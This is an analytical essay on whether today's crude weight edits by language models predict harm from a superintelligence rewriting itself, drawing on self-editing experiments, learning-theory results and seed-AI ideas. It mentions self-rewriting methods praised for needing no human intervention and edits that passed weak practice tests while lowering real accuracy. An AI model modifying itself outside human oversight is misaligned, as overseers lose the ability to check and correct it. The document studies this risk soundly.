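Neither of the two papers on self-rewriting reports a safety test. The first recommends that people evaluate every self-made version for safety as well as skill, and confirm it before use. The second lists the lack of human intervention as one of its method's advantages.

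## What crude edits can tell us about a superintelligent self-modifier

Today's language models often damage networks when they edit them. It is tempting to infer that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, would run the same risk if it edited itself. Nobody can test this directly, but there is evidence on the three premises behind it:

- A trained network's abilities share weights, so a change made for one ability disturbs others, whoever makes it.
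- An editor protects only the abilities that it tests or otherwise takes into account.
- A more capable model has fewer obvious faults, so each edit has less to gain.

Even if all three are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the editor's skill doesn't grow faster than the difficulty of the job.

### Interference under a better editor

In the three-key example, the simplest edit shifts the answer for $k_2$ by 0.6 because $k_2$ overlaps with the edited key, and a superintelligence making the same edit would cause the same shift. If the stored keys span all of a layer's dimensions, nobody can change the layer's weights without shifting at least one answer.

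A better editor can still choose a better kind of edit. Some of the edits that Skianis and Likas collected relied on neurons that become active only when the prompt has the right format. The editing model gave each neuron a key $k$ for that format and a value $v$ to add to the model's internal state. In these networks a neuron's activity comes from multiplying two input signals, and the editor set both to respond to $k$. For an input $x$ with a positive overlap, the neuron therefore adds roughly

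$$(k\cdot x)^2\,v$$

An overlap of 0.6 now causes a shift of 0.36 instead of 0.6, and an overlap of 0.1 causes a shift of only 0.01.

This moved much of the interference to other tasks with the same prompt format. Across 23 working edits of this kind, the largest new neurons had a median activity of 6.1 on their own task, 0.00 on ordinary text, and 4.0 on five other tasks that used the same format. A tester who looked only at ordinary text would have found nothing wrong. So the first premise, that shared weights cause interference under any editor, is correct, but we can't infer from it how much interference a very good editor would cause.

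### Protecting only what is on the list

Current editors clearly fit the second premise. GPT-6 Astra's edits worked much better across four prompt wordings when Skianis and Likas told it that all four would count. But on five other wordings, the edited model's accuracy was only 20.9 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for the unedited model with examples in its prompt. The longer list helped very little with wordings that weren't on it.

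A superintelligence could write far more tests than people do, but it may not have answer keys for its most advanced abilities. A program can check a formal proof, for example, but nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next decade. The superintelligence could also measure the KL divergence between its old and new versions on any text, but that doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. It would therefore probably still leave some abilities unprotected, though fewer than people do.

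### Less left to repair

Much of the success of weight editing so far comes from repairing one fault that is unusually easy to fix. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights, then continue editing with the changed weights. The best versions raised accuracy from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent on grade-school arithmetic and from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent on MATH-500. One version that reached 24.2 per cent on MATH-500 differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

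The edits helped mostly by breaking the same reasoning loops that Astra had repaired, since nearly all the answers they corrected were ones the original model had never finished. Almost anything that breaks the repetition helps, so even random changes can work. In one version of the experiment, the best self-edited model scored 31.9 per cent on arithmetic, and the best model from a random search of the same size scored 32.8 per cent. On MATH-500, however, an equally large random search found no improvement, so the model's proposals were sometimes better than chance.

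Models without such a fault have gained less. The larger of Hu and colleagues' two models is one example, although it had little room to improve on some tests. A capable model has fewer faults that are easy to repair, but it may still have plenty to gain on harder problems.

### Why training hasn't already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, discuss a similar problem in human enhancement. If a drug or a new gene would improve people, why hasn't evolution already produced the same effect? They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge". If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, and all three have counterparts in a trained network, with training in place of evolution.

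The first is "changed tradeoffs". The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce and is a minor one now. A network can likewise end up in conditions that its training rarely covered. The best edit that the 27-billion-weight Qwen model made to itself seems to make old text fade faster from its running summary. This might suit very long reasoning better than it suits the text the model mostly learned from.

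Bostrom and Sandberg warn that a drug that reduces the need for sleep may do harm, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists poorly understand its other functions. Similarly, slow fading may do something useful that no mathematics test measures.

"Value discordance" is the mismatch between what people want and what evolution selects for, namely reproduction. Training similarly favours whatever lowers the loss or earns the reward. If "I don't know" earns no reward, an edit that restores this answer can improve the model by its users' standards, even though the reward did not favour the change.

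The remaining answer, "evolutionary restrictions", is that people have tools evolution lacked. Gradient training moves the weights in small steps along the local slope, while an editor can write a whole calculation at once. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, Gemini 4 Argon worked out the length of every token in a 7-billion-weight model's vocabulary and wrote a rule for counting letters into the weights. The edited model gave the right word length every time, compared with 52.8 per cent after LoRA training on the same 16 examples. The edit changed about 7 billion weights. Perplexity stayed within 0.9 points of the original, but accuracy on easy science questions may have fallen by as much as 8.5 points.

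A network may also lack an improvement because training stopped when the money ran out. Many networks would keep improving with more training. If a network lacks an improvement, that is therefore weaker evidence that the improvement has a hidden drawback than it would be in an animal that evolved over millions of years.

The challenge still helps to explain which edits have worked. There was good reason to expect gains from repairing a model that loops, but much less reason to expect them from editing Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops and which Astra barely improved. The challenge would be harder to meet for a superintelligence that had already made the easy improvements, though such an AI might also be much better at telling which of the remaining ones have hidden drawbacks.

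### When useful changes destroy the conditions for learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, prove that an agent can make a series of changes that each look useful and still end up unable to learn reliably. The agent loses a guarantee about learning from new examples, which is a different harm from forgetting an old skill.

The proof depends on how flexible the agent's possible rules are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer yes if the number is above some cut-off" can label a single number either way, but no cut-off gives yes for 3 and no for 7, so the VC dimension is 1. If a family can fit any labels on all the learner's examples, a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new ones.

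For a family with VC dimension $K$ and a learner with $m$ examples, the error on new cases exceeds the best possible in that family by at most about

$$\sqrt{K/m}$$

if one ignores constants and logarithms. With $K = 100$ and 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 0.1. If the agent changes itself so that $K$ rises to 10,000, the limit becomes 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the VC dimension of everything the agent could turn itself into.

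Their result about destruction needs several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, and the learner always picks the rule that fits them best.
- The agent makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, the score it tries to increase.
- That score never falls when the fit improves, and it always rises when flexibility does.
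- Some further change is always available that adds flexibility and still fits the examples perfectly.

An agent like this keeps accepting changes, and its flexibility grows without limit. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the agent gets a bonus for flexibility whether or not flexibility is useful. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without the bonus can also cross the boundary if nothing limits its growth, but that doesn't show that it would.

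The theorem doesn't apply to an AI that only writes new values into a network of fixed size. If the network has $n$ weights of 16 bits each, it has at most $2^{16n}$ possible settings, so its VC dimension can't exceed $16n$. For a model with 27 billion weights, that limit is 432 billion, which is far too high for the resulting guarantee about generalisation to be useful, but modern networks generalise well without it.

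Wang and colleagues expect this objection and reply that the risk compounds over hundreds of self-modifications. In one of their experiments, an agent with no capacity limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one with a limit. The theorem is therefore most relevant to an AI that keeps adding weights, memory or tools to itself.

As a safeguard, they also propose that the agent accept a change only if its error on separate test examples falls by a clear margin and its flexibility stays below a limit set by the amount of data. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 0.30, the best achievable is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

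But "true error" here means error on the kind of examples the agent sampled. If the agent sampled only mathematics problems, the safeguard would accept a change that made the agent better at mathematics but ruined its other abilities.

### Mended methods and larger models

Some of the worst damage came from flawed methods, which weakens the inference from crude edits to a superintelligence's changes to itself. ROME's sudden collapses disappeared once researchers corrected its code, and newer methods, such as ManiEdit from Liu and colleagues, kept working through series of edits that made older methods fail. A superintelligence would presumably avoid many such mistakes. This is a reason to expect fewer disasters, but not to expect no damage, because better methods have not removed ordinary interference.

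Skill at self-editing also seems to grow with model size. Fan and colleagues had models of four sizes edit themselves, and only the largest improved. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their weights and guessed again when a test showed that this did harm. The 27-billion-weight model based its edit on measurements of its internal states.

Ling and colleagues' results make it harder to explain success by size alone. Their 0.8-billion-weight model improved itself substantially, although it was less than half the size of the 2-billion-weight model that never made an edit in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The smaller model had more help, because a program turned its choices into valid edits, tried each one on a copy and kept those that passed a practice test. The model showed very little understanding of its edits. Its entire explanation for one that passed was "The cost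 of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice problem. A good search can evidently make up for a model that chooses edits poorly when the fault is easy to repair.

Ordinary training is stronger evidence that changing weights without understanding them can do more good than harm. Developers use gradient steps to change billions of weights that nobody can interpret, and their models have become far more capable. Pretraining works partly because its feedback is so broad. If a step damages the model's French grammar, the loss on French text rises and later steps correct the damage. Narrow fine-tuning lacks most of that feedback, which is one reason it causes more forgetting. A self-modifying AI with equally broad feedback might improve a great deal without understanding its own weights.

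### Successors and the seed AI

A superintelligence might build a separate, more capable system instead of altering or retraining itself, a distinction Salib draws. If the new system starts from random weights, it has no old abilities to damage. It could still lack an ability its predecessor had, as a new release of a chatbot sometimes does, and finding this out would require the same kind of testing. But the predecessor would still exist, with its abilities intact.

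An older idea of self-improvement is Yudkowsky's "seed AI" from the early 2000s, a program designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself. It would know what each part of its code was for. Improving one part could make it a better programmer, which would help it improve the next. Conventional programs also have bugs and unexpected side effects, but programmers can usually keep separate functions in separate pieces of code. We can learn little about a seed AI from experiments on networks that store thousands of facts in the same weights.

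Language models turned out very differently, and Yudkowsky's later writing with Soares reflects this. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they suggest that AIs may one day understand their weights well enough to edit them, or that an AI made by gradient descent may work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. The more comprehensible AI would be something like the seed AI. Nobody has shown that a comprehensible system can match a large trained network, so it is hard to say how likely this second possibility is.

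A superintelligence also has options between patching an opaque network and replacing it. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) is part of a small body of work on making networks easier to edit. It describes an earlier method, Editable Neural Networks, which trains a network so that a few gradient steps can correct a mistake without harming other answers. It also notes that ordinary training choices affect how editable a network is. The damage from an edit therefore depends partly on how the network was built, and a superintelligence could build its successor to be easier to edit.

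### Whether damage occurs, goes unnoticed and outweighs the gain

The claim that self-modification is dangerous combines three predictions, which the evidence supports to very different degrees.

The best-supported conclusion is that edits cause damage. Ling and colleagues made 352 random edits to the small Qwen model, one at a time, and compared the changes in its arithmetic score with the score's normal variation without edits. Of the edited scores, 78 fell below the normal range and 24 rose above it, compared with about 18 in each direction if the edits had done nothing. Harmful edits were therefore common and helpful ones rare, even in a model with an easily repaired fault. Carefully chosen edits do much better, but they still lose some earlier right answers. A superintelligence that edited a network with shared weights would probably do some damage too, although it might be too small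 to matter.

There is also good evidence that damage goes unnoticed, at least with present editors. In Ling and colleagues' first set of runs, the program kept any edit that got even one more of 64 practice questions right without lowering the score on either half. More than 40 per cent of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate questions. An edit with no real effect would lower that accuracy about half the time by chance, so these rounds didn't necessarily do serious harm, but the practice test was a poor filter. With four times as many practice questions, the share was still a third for the harder mathematics problems.

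The errors could also build up. In one of the runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance as typical, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 28.4 to 23.4 per cent over eight further rounds, although every edit it kept had passed the practice test.

A superintelligence could presumably run more tests and so catch more of this damage. Whether it would catch enough depends on how well the tests cover its abilities. Greater intelligence should improve that coverage, but we can't tell from the experiments so far by how much.

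The evidence doesn't support the third prediction, that damage is usually large compared with the gain. One of Gemini's edits taught a small model an arithmetic rule that it applied correctly to every new number in the test, but the edit also raised the model's perplexity from 17 to 752,686. Claude Fable 5.1's edits to a larger model taught it new tasks without measurable side effects. The usual measures of side effects are narrow and may have missed some damage. Still, the results vary too much to support a general rule that edits do more harm than good, and ordinary training would be a large exception to it.

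### The measurement that would decide

The deciding quantity is damage per unit of gain, and how it changes as models become more capable. A simple version is

$$r=\frac{\text{share of earlier right answers lost on other tasks}}{\text{gain on the target task}}$$

after subtracting the losses that occur by chance when nobody edits the model. (If there is no gain, any damage is pure loss and the ratio is meaningless.) Researchers would have to measure $r$ in three series of experiments: with better and better editors working on the same model, with the same editor working on larger and larger models, and with models of increasing size editing themselves.

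The first two series matter because $r$ could fall in one and rise in the other. Suppose each step up in the editor's ability halves $r$, while each step up in the edited model's size multiplies it by 1.5 because there is less left to repair. A self-editing model takes both steps at once, so $r$ is multiplied by 0.75 each time and falls to about a quarter of its original value after five steps. If each step up in size instead multiplied $r$ by 3, $r$ would rise to more than seven times its original value after five steps, even with the same improvement in editing skill.

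Existing studies cover only parts of this. Hu and colleagues used one editor on two sizes of model. In the larger one, an edit for following instructions also raised the score on scientific problems from 72.5 to 75.7 per cent, and an edit for scientific problems raised the instruction score from 89.3 to 91.5 per cent. These gains are encouraging, but they are net scores from a few edits, and Hu and colleagues saw losses in other cases. Fan and colleagues had models of four sizes edit themselves, so the editor and the edited model grew together, and we can't separate the effect of a larger editor from that of a larger edited model. They also tested the self-edits only on mathematics.

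Skianis and Likas come closest, with four editors and several model sizes. But only two of the editors worked on models with 7 billion weights or more, and the main measures of side effects at that size were perplexity and one set of science questions.

Marasini and colleagues tested three Claude models of increasing size on the same repair tasks, and the scores rose from 0.300 to 0.381 to 0.404. But each score combines gain and damage. Ignoring the small deductions for size and computation, an edit that achieves half the possible improvement with no damage scores 0.50, and so does one that achieves 60 per cent with an 8 per cent drop elsewhere. The rising scores could therefore come from larger gains, less damage or both, and publishing gain and damage separately would help show which.

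In the meantime, a rough substitute is to count the correct answers lost for each one gained on the same task. The figures below come from Hu and colleagues' mathematics edit and Fan and colleagues' two studies of self-editing.

| Edit | Gained | Lost | Lost per answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's mathematics edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 377 answers | 19 answers | 0.05 |
| The 27B model's best mathematics edit to itself | 439 answers | 182 answers | 0.41 |
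| The 27B agent's edit for household tasks | 15.5% of attempts | 11.9% of attempts | 0.77 |

The ratio is much higher for the more capable model, as we would expect if the inference were right. But when the real gain is small, random changes in answers make up most of both columns, which pushes the ratio towards 1. The editors and tasks also differed, and none of these figures includes damage to other abilities.

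A proper test would compare each edited model with the unedited one on many unrelated tasks, repeat the editing several times for each combination of editor and model, and include a random search with the same budget, as Ling and colleagues recommend. It would also need long series of edits, each made to the model the previous edit produced. If $r$ kept falling as models of increasing size edited themselves, the inference from today's crude edits would look weak, at least for models not far beyond those tested. If $r$ kept rising, the trade-off in self-editing would get worse as models became more capable, even if each model was a better editor than the one before.
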